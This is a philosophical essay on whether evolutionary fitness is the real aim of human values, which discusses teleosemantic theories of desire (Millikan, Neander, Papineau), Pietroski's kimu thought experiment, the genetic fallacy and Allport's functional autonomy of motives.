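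Critics in the comments objected that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not large total numbers. Suppose a gene helps its carriers at everyone's expense. In a population of 1,000 animals, the 500 carriers leave one surviving offspring each and the others leave 0.9. The next generation has 950 animals, but the carriers' share has risen from 50% to 52.6%. If this continues, the gene can take over while the population shrinks. Cannell answers that humans have done well on any reasonable measure, so the choice of measure makes no difference.

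Even if Cannell is right about that, a species can be numerous without any of its members wanting it to be. Another commenter pointed out that cattle do even better than humans by total population weight, because people breed them for food. It would be odd to conclude that cattle aim at fitness. So Cannell's figures are compatible with everything Soares says about what people value.

Kaj Sotala disputes the idea that selection has fitness as its target. In *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* (2023), Sotala imagines a breeder who likes pale moths and starts with 100 of them, in which the pale version of a colour gene makes up 60% of the copies. The breeder lets all the moths with two pale copies reproduce, three-quarters of those with one, and half of those with none, which raises the pale version's share to 67.5% in the next generation. If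 each parent contributes 100 sperm or eggs, each pale copy leaves 45 copies on average and each dark copy 32.5. Those two numbers are the fitnesses of the two versions. But the breeder was selecting for paleness, and fitness only measures how strong that selection was. *Concepts of fitness and selection* similarly argues that, on each of four major definitions, fitness can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection.

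One reply is that the breeder's choice of colour determines which moths reproduce, whereas in the wild the favoured colour is whichever one helps moths to survive and reproduce. In English cities, dark moths spread when soot hid them from birds, and pale ones spread again when the air cleared. This seems right to me as an account of selection in general, and it makes "selection for fitness" a tolerable shorthand. It does not affect the question of what people want, since neither the shorthand nor Sotala's replacement for it describes a motive.

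Sotala also addresses motives, and argues that a desire for sex was never enough for people to raise children, because infants die if nobody wants to look after them. This corrects a common story in which people only ever wanted sex, and contraception then cut the link between sex and children. Among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, fieldworkers recorded 141 births, of which 54 ended in infanticide. These mothers may not have been acting against their fitness, since abandoning one infant may have left them better able to raise others. But the figures suggest that raising a child depended on a desire to do so, separate from the desire for sex. Most people still have that desire. Sotala cites a 2022 study in which all but 22% of respondents had children or wanted them.

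### Children and copies of genes

For most of human history, people who wanted children of their own would have done much the same things as people who wanted to spread their genes, but today the two aims can lead people to do different things.

| What someone does | Do they get a child to raise? | Do they pass on their genes? |
|---|---|---|
| Has a child and raises it | Yes | Yes |
| Adopts an unrelated child | Yes | No |
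| Donates sperm or eggs, and a child is born | No | Yes |

Someone who wanted only to spread their genes would rather donate sperm or eggs than adopt, and someone who wanted only a child to love would prefer the reverse. Many people are somewhere in between, and couples often go through years of fertility treatment before they consider adopting. They may want a child who takes after them both, or the experience of pregnancy. These wishes give genetic parenthood some importance, but one or two children usually satisfy them. Few parents who learned that a hospital had switched their baby six years ago would happily exchange the child they had raised for the one who shared their genes.

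Care for unrelated children can have an evolutionary explanation too. *Paternal Care by Genetic Fathers and Stepfathers I* (Anderson, Kaplan and Lancaster, 1999) proposes a model in which a man's care for a child depends partly on how it affects his relationship with the child's mother. Kindness to stepchildren might therefore have helped some men have children of their own. But a stepfather who sits up all night with a feverish child may want only for the child to get better.

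### What would people choose if they knew all this?

Soares describes another case that bears on informed choice, in which your children move from biological bodies to silicon and no longer have genomes. Parents might have many worries about this, but the missing DNA would probably be a minor one. A commenter, TurnTrout, objected that our evolutionary history does not determine whether fitness has to involve DNA or could include other copies of the same information. If so, people who wanted to adopt fitness as their aim would first have to choose a version of it, and they would need some other value to guide that choice.

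In the other case, you die now, and something made from your atoms spreads your genes as effectively as possible. Most people would refuse, but they might refuse any offer that involved dying. Soares tries to allow for this by adding that he would accept if the replacement promoted his own considered values instead. The comparison is not quite fair, because he expects such a replacement would bring him back to life.

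Thought experiments like these mostly show how people who read essays about them react. Evolutionary biologists provide a rough check, since they understand fitness better than anyone and aren't known for being especially eager to donate sperm. It would be harder to interpret the choices of people who had been told all their lives that fitness was their real aim. Alex Flint, another commenter on Soares's essay, observes that people who wrongly believe they ultimately value money can come to live more and more as if they did. Someone who took up fitness in this way would not be endorsing it, because the choice would rest on a mistake about their own motives.

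Some people do want many descendants. Cannell mentions the old nobility, who talked of bloodlines, as people who consciously pursued something like fitness. Some may have, but a duke who wanted an heir for his title and estate had a different aim. We could distinguish the two aims by telling him that he had thirty healthy children by women he had forgotten. If he wanted to spread his genes, he would be overjoyed. Cannell adds that if other motives for having children failed too often, genes that led people to pursue fitness consciously would become more common. That could make the premise false of our distant descendants, though still true of most people now.

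The economist Robin Hanson has a different reason for caring about something close to fitness. In essays on "cultural drift" since 2024, Hanson argues that when there were many small cultures, those with harmful customs tended to die out or lose ground to their neighbours. Now a few large, rich cultures dominate, and they can survive for a long time with values that would once have ruined them. Falling fertility is one of Hanson's main examples. If it continues, isolated groups with large families, such as the Amish, may eventually replace everyone else. Hanson concludes that people who want their values to last should care whether their culture is adaptive, meaning able to sustain itself and spread.

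This is a good reason for someone who values free inquiry, for example, to want future generations who will practise it. But it supports adaptiveness as a means of protecting free inquiry, so it would no longer persuade that person if their culture had to give up free inquiry to become adaptive. A culture also doesn't have to spread its members' genes to last. Benedictine monasteries have survived for about fifteen centuries by recruiting other people's children.

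## Is fitness the real function of a value?

A heart is for pumping blood, whatever its owner thinks. A defender of function-based translation could say the same of a value. The woman with the bowl may have no wish to spread her genes, but perhaps her loyalty to her grandmother is for spreading them, just as her heart is for pumping blood. If so, fitness would be the true answer to her question even though she dislikes it.

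Philosophers have argued about biological functions since the 1970s. Many hoped that functions could explain how a mental state can be about something, so they needed to say exactly what a given state is for. They ran into the same regress as the woman, and their usual example was the frog.

### What makes an effect a function

Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping is their function. On the most widely held account, this is because pumping helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, and thumping didn't. A trait's function, on this account, is its selected effect, which is the effect that explains why natural selection kept the trait. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping, because that is what earlier hearts did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* quotes a 1991 definition by the philosopher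 Karen Neander. In outline, a trait's function is whatever traits of its type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and so caused selection to favour the genes for the trait.

On Ruth Millikan's theory, one of the best known in this field, a woman's wish to feed her grandmother's spirit can have an evolutionary function even though nobody had that wish before she did. Millikan's example, as Kingsbury explains it in *A Proper Understanding of Millikan*, is a chameleon on a blotched log, which may show a pattern that no chameleon has ever shown before. The pattern has no history of selection, but the mechanism that produced it does, and the pattern inherits that mechanism's function of hiding the animal from predators. A new desire can likewise inherit functions from the mechanisms that produce desires.

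### The frog's many functions

The frog *Rana pipiens* snaps out its tongue when a small dark thing moves across its view. If all goes well, it catches a fly, the fly reaches its stomach, nutrients enter its blood, and the frog lives to produce offspring. All of these are selected effects of snapping, since catching flies helped ancestral frogs only if they swallowed and digested them. The test that excludes the heart's thumping doesn't exclude any of these effects, because they all contributed to reproduction and thumping did not. In *Is Representation Rife?*, David Papineau calls such a series a "concertina" of functions.

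Neander's example is a gene that changes the shape of an antelope's haemoglobin. The antelope takes up more oxygen, so it can live on higher ground, where it finds richer summer pasture, stays healthier and has more young. Selection favoured the gene because of all these effects.

There is also a choice of how to describe a single link. The frog catches a fly, but it also catches a small dark moving thing and a piece of food. Manolo Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, shows mathematically that selection cannot decide between such descriptions. In a simplified form of his calculation, let $F$ be the property that we say the frog is trying to catch, and let $w_F$ be the average gain in fitness from snapping at something that has it. The average gain per snap is then

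$$P(F)\,w_F + P(\text{not } F)\,w_{\text{not } F}.$$

Suppose the frog snaps 100 times, gaining 1 point for each of 90 flies and losing half a point for each of 10 specks of dirt. If $F$ is "fly", the frog is right 90 times and wrong 10 times, and the average is $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.85$. If $F$ is "small dark moving thing", the frog is right every time, but each success is worth only 0.85 on average, so the result is the same. Any other $F$ also gives 0.85, because the formula only divides the same 100 snaps into right and wrong ones before averaging their points. How fast the snapping mechanism spreads depends on this average.

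### Papineau's answer

In *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, a chapter of his 1993 book *Philosophical Naturalism*, Papineau uses functions to explain what a desire is a desire for. Wanting ice cream may lead someone to eat some and spill some on a shirt. The result that satisfies the desire is "that effect which it is the desire's biological purpose to produce", meaning the effect it was selected for producing. This selection can happen through learning as well as evolution, so the theory does not require an innate desire for ice cream.

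Papineau argues that this theory doesn't make every desire a desire to pass on genes. It seems to, because natural selection favours whatever passes on genes, so passing them on might be the single purpose of all our mental states. But he says the human decision-making system picks the action most likely to satisfy the desires a person has at the time, for things like warmth, sex and chocolate ice cream. Our ancestors could work out how to get these more easily than how to spread their genes.

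This fits the view of people as adaptation-executers, but it doesn't stop the regress. The theory was supposed to derive what a desire is for from its selected effects, and the reply assumes that the desires are for warmth and sex. If we look only at selected effects, the desire for sex spread because it led to sex, which led to conception and then children. The theory so far doesn't explain why sex satisfies the desire but conception and children do not. Papineau raises this objection himself in *Is Representation Rife?* and answers it with an idea borrowed from Neander.

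### What is a sweet tooth for?

Neander's idea and its rivals are easiest to compare on a single desire, such as Kingsbury's example of the desire to eat something sweet. This desire led our ancestors to eat sweet things, which gave them sugar, which raised their blood sugar, which gave them energy, which helped them survive and reproduce. Eating sweet things also produced a pleasant taste, which is what the eater wants, but the energy came from the sugar.

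Neander asks what would count as a malfunction. If oxygen fails to reach the muscles, the heart may be at fault while the lungs work perfectly. If blood leaves the lungs without oxygen, the lungs are more likely to be at fault. So although the lungs help supply the muscles, their own function is to put oxygen into the blood. To find a part's own function, we divide the body into components until that part appears as a single unit, then take the most immediate effect it is supposed to have. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, applies this to thirst. The desire for water has done its job once water is in the body, even if the stomach is diseased and the water does no good.

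By this test, a sweet tooth is for eating sweet things. If someone eats a pear but cannot absorb the sugar, the problem is in their gut, and their desire has worked as it should. This agrees with what most people would say they want.

But the test may not stop there. Papineau writes that only an absence of sexual activity implies that the desire for sex is malfunctioning, yet plenty of people with a healthy desire for sex have no partner. Similarly, if someone wants a pear and finds the shop shut, their desire is malfunctioning only if it failed to make them look for food. So the most immediate function of a sweet tooth seems to be making people try to get sweet things, even though someone who wants a pear wouldn't be satisfied with just having tried to get one.

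Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, asks why the function of the frog's prey-catching system should be to catch insects rather than non-poisonous insects, since the frog has no other system for keeping out the poisonous ones. The same question arises for people's response to sweetness, since lead acetate is sweet but poisonous. Peter Schulte (2019), in *Naturalizing the content of desire*, calls the standard approach to desires "deeply problematic" and proposes a different account of basic desires.

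Millikan proposes asking which system uses the mental state as a representation. Digestion benefits when someone acts on a desire for something sweet, but the digestive system does not use the desire as a representation. Kingsbury argues that the desire's users are the mechanisms that draw inferences and cause behaviour. These mechanisms combine the desire with beliefs about what is sweet and where it is, which leads the person to take some chocolate from a desk drawer. The desire is therefore to eat something sweet, so sugar-free sweets satisfy it.

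The philosopher Jerry Fodor suspected that this reasoning is circular, because we seem to need to know what a person wants before we can know that these mechanisms are supposed to produce the eating of sweet things rather than the intake of sugar. Kingsbury replies that the function is to bring about a certain state of affairs, and that looking at what the person wants is only the easiest way to find out which one. That may save the theory from circularity, but it would not help the woman with the bowl. She is asking what her wish was for because its object has disappeared. If she has to know what she wants before she can identify the function, she cannot use the function to work out what to want next.

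Millikan's approach may not always stop so early, either. Neander's counterexample is a male hoverfly that chases females. His ancestors reproduced only when the female was fertile, no bat ate her before she laid her eggs, and the young were also fertile. So the male's signal should mean something like "fertile female who will escape the bats", and he would be making a mistake whenever he chased any other female. Millikan replies that the male's eyes receive no information about fertility. But Martínez points out that they do, in a weak sense. Suppose 1,000 things fly past, including 100 females, of which 90 are fertile, and the male responds to all the females and to 100 other things. Only 9% of the things that fly past are fertile females, but 45% of the things he responds to are. His response therefore raises the odds of a fertile female, even though he cannot tell fertile females from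 infertile ones. Similarly, a sweet taste once raised the odds of sugar, of energy and of surviving the winter. Marc Artiga argues along similar lines in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that asking about the user rules out things like patterns of light on the eye, but still leaves "nourishing", "not poisonous" and "fitness-enhancing".

Carolyn Price holds that every trait has exactly one correct function and sets several conditions for identifying it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Berent Enç agrees that theories of this kind need such a result but doubts that her conditions deliver it. Price also thinks that we say what someone wants in order to make sense of what they do. If we judged a sweet tooth by that standard, a desire for energy might look like a better reason to eat a pear than a desire for a sweet taste. But a desire for energy would not explain well why people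 drink diet cola when they know it contains almost none.

Bergman suggests we stop looking for a single answer. Experts have disagreed for decades about what the frog's signal means, and about what a successful theory should say about it. Bergman thinks this is because the signal has several meanings at once. Bergman (2024), *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, stresses that there are still limits on what an indeterminate signal can mean. Nobody thinks the frog's signal means "helicopter", for example. If we extended this view to a sweet tooth, the trait would be for sweet food, sugar, energy and offspring, and no fact would make one of these its real function. The woman with the bowl would have a list of things to preserve, much like the one she started with.

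Bergman does not apply the view to desires himself, and he argues that human beliefs have definite contents. The frog's signal leads only to a snap, but a person can use a belief in countless plans and inferences, and its content is whatever must be true for all of them to work. A similar argument seems plausible for a sweet tooth. People act on it by buying honey, choosing diet cola and passing over bread, which contains energy but isn't sweet. These choices all depend on sweetness. But this argument relies on how people use the desire now, and would work just as well if we knew nothing about their ancestors.

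Papineau's frog example supports a similar point. The frog's signal can mean "fly" to the system that catches prey, "stomach-filler" to the larger system that also swallows it, and "nutrient source" to the still larger system that digests it. Each system has its own function by Neander's test, but the test doesn't determine which system to look at. In a footnote, Papineau admits that human mental states face the same problem. If we treat the desire for sex as part of a system for producing children, a belief about possible sexual partners becomes a belief about possible co-parents. He says we have to insist that only the system of beliefs and desires counts to get definite contents. This is in effect a stopping rule. Papineau adopts it because a theory of content needs definite contents, but a person deciding what to live for would need a different reason.

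### The kimu

The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented a species, the kimu, to show that an evolutionary account can badly misdescribe what a creature wants. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave one of them a mechanism that produces a brain state, B, in response to red things. Kimu that inherit the mechanism enjoy the sensation, and every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the rising sun or some red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at that hour, and the mutation spreads only because the climbers escape them.

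On Millikan's theory, B represents an absence of snorf, because acting on B helped the kimu survive when snorf were absent, and nothing in a kimu's brain represents red. Yet it is natural to say that B represents red and that the kimu climb because they like seeing it. Pietroski suggests a test in which someone plants a red flag in the middle of a crowd of snorf. The kimu will eagerly go and join the snorf. They may never have seen a snorf, and might not recognise one in front of them.

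Millikan accepts the conclusion and says that B means something like "fewer snorf this way". In her view, Pietroski confuses what a state represents with what triggers it. A tortoise cannot see that anything is nutritious, but it can recognise from visible signs that food is present. Price defends Millikan's reading, arguing that it makes better sense of the kimu's behaviour, since escaping predators is a better reason to climb a hill than looking at a sunrise.

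Price's argument does not seem strong, since plenty of people climb hills to look at sunrises and need no further reason. If the kimu are trying to avoid snorf, their behaviour around the red flag is very hard to explain, unless red things make them incapable of noticing snorf. Neander's later theory of perception also supports Pietroski's view. On that theory, what a perceptual state represents depends on what the perceptual system evolved to respond to, and the kimu's mechanism responds to red. Selection could not have favoured the mechanism for responding to an absence of snorf, because it never responded to that.

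Suppose that a translator has to preserve the kimu's values when their world model changes. They learn physics, and their new theory includes wavelengths of light but not redness. If the translator preserves what the kimu enjoy, it will look for whatever now gives them that experience, and the hill at dawn will do. If it preserves the effect that explains why the habit survived, which is avoiding snorf, it could just as well build a fence around the valley and let the kimu sleep past dawn. It could also trace the value further back, because avoiding snorf was useful only for staying alive, and staying alive was useful only for having young. It might then replace both the hill and the fence with a breeding programme.

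Once they heard about the snorf, the kimu would probably want a fence to avoid being eaten, but they would want it as well as the sunrise. If the snorf died out, the climb would lose its old evolutionary benefit, but the kimu would have just as much reason to go up and look. So the translator should preserve the sunrise and tell them about the snorf. Even if Millikan is right about what B represents, that settles only a question about meaning and gives the kimu no reason to stop enjoying their mornings on the hill.

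### Is fitness an effect at all?

According to the argument about function-based translation, the series of answers ends at fitness. One objection is that fitness is not in the series, just as a swimmer's time is not one of the things she does in a race. A time of 58 seconds measures how fast she dived in, swam two lengths and touched the wall. If selectors use times to choose a team, the times explain why the team is full of people with strong shoulders, but the shoulders are still for pulling the swimmer through the water.

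In Neander's definition, functions are the effects that contributed to fitness, so fitness is the standard that separates functions from other effects, such as the heart's thumping. If fitness were the real function of a trait, the heart, the lungs and a sweet tooth would all have the same function, and we could not use functions to tell them apart. Kaj Sotala's moth breeder example supports a similar claim, that fitness measures the strength of selection and is not its target.

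The hoverfly example gives a further reason to think so. Having offspring helped ancestral hoverflies to leave descendants only if the offspring had offspring too. There is always another generation, so the series of effects has no end. Fitness can look like the end because biologists stop at some point and count the descendants.

I think this objection is correct, and it removes one source of fitness's apparent authority. Fitness is not the last answer to "what was it for?", so people who assume the last answer is the truest have no reason to choose fitness. But the objection doesn't help the woman with the bowl much. If we cross out the bottom row of her table, the row above still gives having more surviving relatives as the point of helping her kin, and she is hardly more likely to accept that as the point of loving her grandmother. An endless series of answers also makes it more urgent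 to find a reason for stopping somewhere.

### From a function to a reason

Neander and Millikan each offer a way to pick one link. Someone who already had a reason to preserve, for instance, whatever a desire gets people to seek could use their work to say more exactly what that is, but neither tries to supply the reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, defenders of these theories may all agree that a function implies nothing about what anyone *ought* to do without further premises. When they say that a trait is "supposed" to do something, they mean only that it can malfunction. A diabetic patient, for example, might be glad to learn that their taste for sugar had stopped working properly.

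In some cases the function is plainly a bad guide. Papineau imagines Cuthbert Coward, who would much rather stay unhurt than win a battle. Selection may have given people a tendency to believe, whatever the evidence, that they will not be hurt in an unavoidable fight, because those who held back lost the spoils. If Cuthbert forms this belief, charges in and is badly wounded, the belief has served its special biological purpose, even though anyone who cared about him would have told him the truth.

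We can also imagine someone with no functions at all. In 1987, Donald Davidson described a being now known as Swampman, an exact physical copy of Davidson created by a chance collision of particles. Suppose a similar accident produced a copy of the woman with the bowl. The copy has no ancestors, so nothing in her has a selected effect, and on most teleological theories she has no real beliefs or desires either. Many people find this hard to accept. Defenders reply that their theory is about what desires actually are, just as chemistry is about what water actually is, and that intuitions about a freak accident cannot refute it. But suppose the copy stood in the kitchen, apparently close to tears, and asked what to do with the bowl now that there are no spirits. Telling her that she had no evolutionary history, and so nothing to preserve, would not answer her question.

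## Does a value's origin tell for or against it?

The copy of the woman with the bowl has no ancestors, but what she does in the kitchen still seems to matter to her. If she can do without an evolutionary history, perhaps the original woman can ignore hers. Many people find such a history hard to ignore. When they learn that natural selection produced their love for their children, some feel that the love is a trick, and others feel they have found out what it was really about.

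Both reactions judge a value by where it came from. The genetic fallacy is to judge a belief or value by its origin alone when the origin does not bear on its merits. "Genetic" here refers to origins, not genes.

### The genetic fallacy

In *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021), the philosopher Maarten Boudry gives the example of smoking bans. Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and when other countries later considered bans, the tobacco industry reminded everyone that the idea had come from the Nazis. But the evidence that smoking is harmful is overwhelming, and it would be just as good if the Nazi party had never existed.

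The term "genetic fallacy" dates from the 1920s or 1930s and at first had a narrower meaning. *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (Srinivasan, 2019) explains that Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel used it for two mistakes in a 1934 logic textbook. One is to assume that whatever is logically simplest must have come first in time, as early theorists did when they tried to work out how language or government began using reason alone. The other is to suppose that the history of a science, an art or an institution can replace an analysis of its structure.

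In 1938 Hans Reichenbach drew a related distinction between how somebody arrives at a theory (the "context of discovery") and what supports it (the "context of justification"). Reichenbach had lost his post in Berlin in 1933 and was writing in Istanbul. Srinivasan suggests that he wanted to answer the Nazis, who condemned theories because Jews had proposed them. According to Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, Wesley Salmon later defined the genetic fallacy as treating matters of discovery as matters of justification. People now use the term for beliefs of any kind. Some textbooks apply it only to attempts to discredit a belief, while others include attempts to support one.

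### When an origin is evidence

In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, Klement (2002) sets out several sound ways to reason from a belief's origin. For example, if someone believes that the cat is on the mat because they looked at it in good light from a few feet away, the belief is probably true, since beliefs formed that way nearly always are.

It is much harder to show from a belief's origin that the belief is false. Someone who consults a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, will still be right about half the time. To conclude that their belief is probably false, we would need to know that the process is "anti-reliable", meaning it produces false beliefs much more often than true ones. Klement thinks such processes are rare, and gives the example of teenagers determined to believe the opposite of what their parents believe.

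A little probability theory makes the difference exact. Let $T$ be the claim that the belief is true, $F$ the claim that it is false, and $B$ the fact that the process produced it. Then

$$\frac{P(T \mid B)}{P(F \mid B)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(F)} \times \frac{P(B \mid T)}{P(B \mid F)}.$$

The last fraction is the probability that the process would produce the belief if the belief is true, divided by the probability that it would if the belief is false. For good eyesight the fraction is well above 1, so the belief's existence is evidence of its truth. For the eight-ball it is exactly 1, so the toy's answer shouldn't change how likely we think the claim is. It is below 1 only if the process is anti-reliable.

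Boudry's main example appears to conflict with this. At a Ouija board séance, people rest their hands on a glass and ask a dead person to spell out messages. The glass moves although nobody means to push it. Psychologists explain this by the ideomotor response, small muscle movements that people make without noticing. Boudry thinks it absurd to deny that this explanation makes the participants' belief in ghosts less likely to be true.

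Suppose Anna thinks before the séance that there is a 1% chance that spirits exist, which is odds of 1 to 99. The glass spells out her late uncle's nickname, and she judges this 200 times as likely if spirits exist as if they don't. Her odds rise to 200 to 99, or about 67%. Then she reads about the ideomotor response and realises that relatives who knew the nickname would have steered the glass towards it whether or not spirits exist. The spelling is now about equally likely either way, so Anna is back at 1%. The explanation took away all her evidence for spirits but, as Klement would insist, gave her none against them. Someone who came to the séance 60% sure on other grounds would go back to 60%.

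Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly argues in *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008) that a belief's causes bear on its reliability, so we should consider them when we have nothing better. The fallacy is to treat them as settling the matter when other evidence exists. We trust a chess move recommended by Deep Blue because we know how the program searches for moves and cannot check the move ourselves. The chemist Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but chemists have since found so much experimental evidence for it that the dream no longer matters.

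Yudkowsky adds that people seldom reconsider enough when a source turns out to be bad. Those who stop believing that God wrote the Bible, yet still find all its moral advice right, should be suspicious of so convenient a conclusion. They also shouldn't conclude that the opposite of each piece of advice is true. The woman with the bowl might apply this to the feud that her grandmother's spirit supposedly insisted on. If she thought the neighbours were wicked because the spirit disliked them, she no longer has a reason to think so, but she hasn't learned that they are good.

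### Two opposite mistakes

Now take the love of children again, and grant that natural selection produced it. Someone who feels that this discredits the love might argue as follows:

1. Natural selection gave people a love of their children because the love helped to spread their genes.
2. It would have done so whether or not the love was worth having.
3. So the love is not worth having.

The conclusion follows only if a process that ignores whether values are worth having produces only worthless ones. That premise is the counterpart of Klement's anti-reliable process, and it is no more plausible. Selection also gave people a dislike of being burned, which is worth having.

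It is hard to see why we should accept the more cautious premise that a value is worth having only if people acquired it *because* it was worth having. Few of anyone's values would pass that test. The wish to hold only values with a respectable origin would probably fail it too, since anyone who has that wish got it from some mixture of evolution and upbringing.

The opposite argument begins from the same fact:

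1. Natural selection gave people a love of their children because the love helped to spread their genes.
2. So spreading genes is the true aim of the love.
3. So people who love their children should aim to spread their genes.

Concluding that fitness is a value's true aim assumes that whatever explains why a value exists is also what it aims at. Cohen and Nagel's warning about history and structure applies here. The history of parental love explains why it is common. To find out what it aims at, we have to look at what parents try to bring about and what satisfies them. A parent is satisfied when their adopted daughter recovers from pneumonia.

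The last step needs another premise, that people should adopt whatever purpose lies behind their values. Suppose a couple had a son because they wanted help on the farm. Their purpose explains why he exists, but he isn't misunderstanding himself if he becomes a dentist. People have even less reason to adopt fitness as their purpose, because no one ever intended them to pursue it.

Some people make both mistakes, dismissing their ordinary values as illusions that evolution produced and then treating fitness as the only real value left. But if the fact that selection favoured something is no evidence that it is worth having, it is no reason to value fitness either.

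### What an unreliable origin can undermine

The woman with the bowl believes in her grandmother's spirit and is fond of her grandmother. Explaining where each came from affects the belief and the fondness very differently.

Boudry describes a possible explanation of the belief from the cognitive science of religion, the hypothesis that human brains detect agents too readily. An ancestor who mistook the wind for a predator lost a little time, but failing to notice a real predator could be fatal. So people sometimes sense a presence where there is none. If the woman's evidence was that she often felt someone with her in the kitchen, this hypothesis weakens it, because she would have had the feeling even if the kitchen were empty. It would also weaken her case if she reasoned that there must be some truth in the belief because so many peoples have honoured spirits. Klement points out that anyone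 who argues that a belief is true because people hold it invites other explanations of why they hold it, and that offering one is not a fallacy.

The woman's affection is a final value, meaning that she values her grandmother for her own sake and not only as a means to something else. If I believe there is soup in the pan and there isn't any, I have made a mistake, but wanting soup when there isn't any is not a mistake. Since a final desire is neither true nor false, we cannot call the process that produced it unreliable without saying what the process was supposed to get right. The woman may learn that children become attached to whoever feeds them, and that this attachment once helped them survive. The fact that she would have grown fond of the neighbours' grandmother had she been born next door is no reason to be less fond of her own.

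Many desires do rest on beliefs, though, and can fail when those beliefs do. If she discovered that there was no spirit, her wish to please it could survive only as a habit or a feeling. Her affection also rests on beliefs, such as the belief that her grandmother was kind to her. If old letters convinced her otherwise, she might lose the affection too. She would then be responding to facts about her grandmother, not to facts about how attachment evolved.

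The origin of a desire can also matter because of something else the person values. A man who discovers that years of advertising made him loyal to a brand of watch may decide to give up that loyalty. He dislikes being manipulated, and the advertisers set out to manipulate him, so he can reject the loyalty without thinking it was false. Similarly, a speaker at the University of Oxford's *Post-Kantian European Philosophy Seminar* (2025) describes someone who holds liberal values just because they grew up in a liberal household, and who therefore seems to have reason to review them. But the speaker adds that whether to endorse a value depends only on its value, much as whether to endorse a belief depends on its truth. A review may well be sensible, but it has to consider the values themselves and not only the household.

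The contrast between beliefs and final values is less clear where a value comes with a claim about what is valuable. The woman may believe that everybody owes something to their dead, and that people who disagree are wrong. If there are moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks, an unreliable origin might undercut this belief. Her fondness for her grandmother does not depend on there being such truths, but arguments that evolution undermines moral beliefs in this way do, as Kahane (2011) points out in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*.

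### The banker who misses the sea

A motive can also outlast the need that produced it. The psychologist Gordon Allport called this "functional autonomy" in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), where he argued against psychologists who traced every adult motive to a few instincts or childhood wishes. One of his examples is a man who went to sea to earn a living and came to love it. He is now a wealthy banker and no longer needs a sailor's wages, but he misses the sea more and more. A musician may have started to practise because somebody sneered at her playing, and now loves her instrument although nobody sneers any longer. A good workman cannot bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when careful work costs him money.

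Allport also describes a mother who does not want her child and at first looks after him only because she fears the law and the neighbours' opinion. She comes to love him through looking after him. Years later he is a criminal who drains her resources, and the neighbours criticise her for indulging him, but she stands by him. Allport calls any bond that remains between a motive and its origin "historical, not functional".

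Allport uses "functional" for what keeps a motive going now, whereas the functions in the previous section are effects that explain why selection kept a trait. His examples show how translating a value into its function can go wrong even within a single life. If we should keep what a value was for, and the banker's love of the sea was for earning a living as a sailor, then his salary now gives him everything he was after, a conclusion he would hardly accept. The objection is stronger for fitness, because the sailor did once want the wages, while our ancestors never had fitness as a motive.

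Allport also offers experimental evidence. Willard Olson painted rats' ears with collodion, a sticky, irritating liquid that made the rats scratch and clean their ears. A month after the experiment began, a microscope showed no trace of irritation, but these rats still made many more cleaning movements than untreated ones.

One criticism is that "functional autonomy" only names such motives and does not explain them. William McDougall had already raised a related objection to an earlier version of the idea, asking why people who have walked and dressed themselves for decades don't develop a passion for walking and dressing if a means can turn into an end. Allport replies that a skill drives people only while they are still perfecting it. He says a child learning to dress does so for fun and stops caring once it is easy, but nobody ever fully masters art, science or love. This fits the musician.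 It is less convincing about the banker, who may already have been a competent sailor, and it doesn't explain why one retired sailor longs for the sea while another is glad to be rid of it. Allport also objects that the physiology of hunger and conditioning was no better understood, which is a fair reply to his rivals but doesn't explain functional autonomy. Still, we can accept that motives outlive their causes without knowing how, just as people accepted that children resemble their parents long before they knew about DNA.

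A motive's survival does not show that it is worth keeping. Allport's examples include phobias, such as that of William Ellery Leonard, who traced his terror to a childhood fright with a locomotive but remained as frightened as ever. Leonard would gladly have lost his fear, while the banker would presumably want to keep his longing for the sea. Both motives have outlived their causes, so the difference between them is how each man regards his own.

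### If she had grown up somewhere else

The woman's conviction that people owe something to their dead is more vulnerable to doubts about its origin than her affection is. If she had grown up in another family or country, she might have been equally sure that people owe the dead nothing. Srinivasan calls the resulting worry "genealogical anxiety", and in her earlier paper she examines whether it is rational.

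Srinivasan (2015), in *The Archimedean Urge*, considers five arguments for giving up our philosophical judgements, including moral ones, because of their origins. One is that a judgement is no more likely to be true than false, given only its causes. But we usually have other evidence. Suppose Mary tells the truth exactly half the time, and she says that Liz is in Hawaii. Given only Mary's word, the chance that Liz is there is 50%, but it is far lower if you have just seen Liz in Oxford.

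Srinivasan finds an argument from unreliability more promising. Many philosophers hold that a belief counts as knowledge only if the person could not easily have gone wrong by using the same method. If the woman formed her conviction by accepting what her elders taught her, then with different elders she could easily have arrived at the opposite conviction by the same method. So she has evidence that her method is unreliable, and unless she can answer it, she should give up the conviction.

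She might reply that this was not her method. Perhaps she thought about promises made to people who later died, and about how she would like others to treat her own wishes. The critic will say that her upbringing made those considerations seem important, and that she is still only repeating what her elders taught her. There is no neutral way to decide how broadly to describe a method. Nearly every method sometimes leads to error if it is described very broadly, and a method that led to a true belief can never fail if it is described narrowly enough. Srinivasan argues that each side ends up assuming what it needs to prove.

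The critic's principle that knowledge requires a reliable method is itself a philosophical judgement. Srinivasan suspects that people are more likely to accept or reject such principles if they studied philosophy at Oxford in the early twenty-first century. If judgements that depend on one's education are suspect, so are the critic's premises. The critic's conclusion may still be true, and if the woman accepts those premises herself, her own views give her a reason to doubt her conviction.

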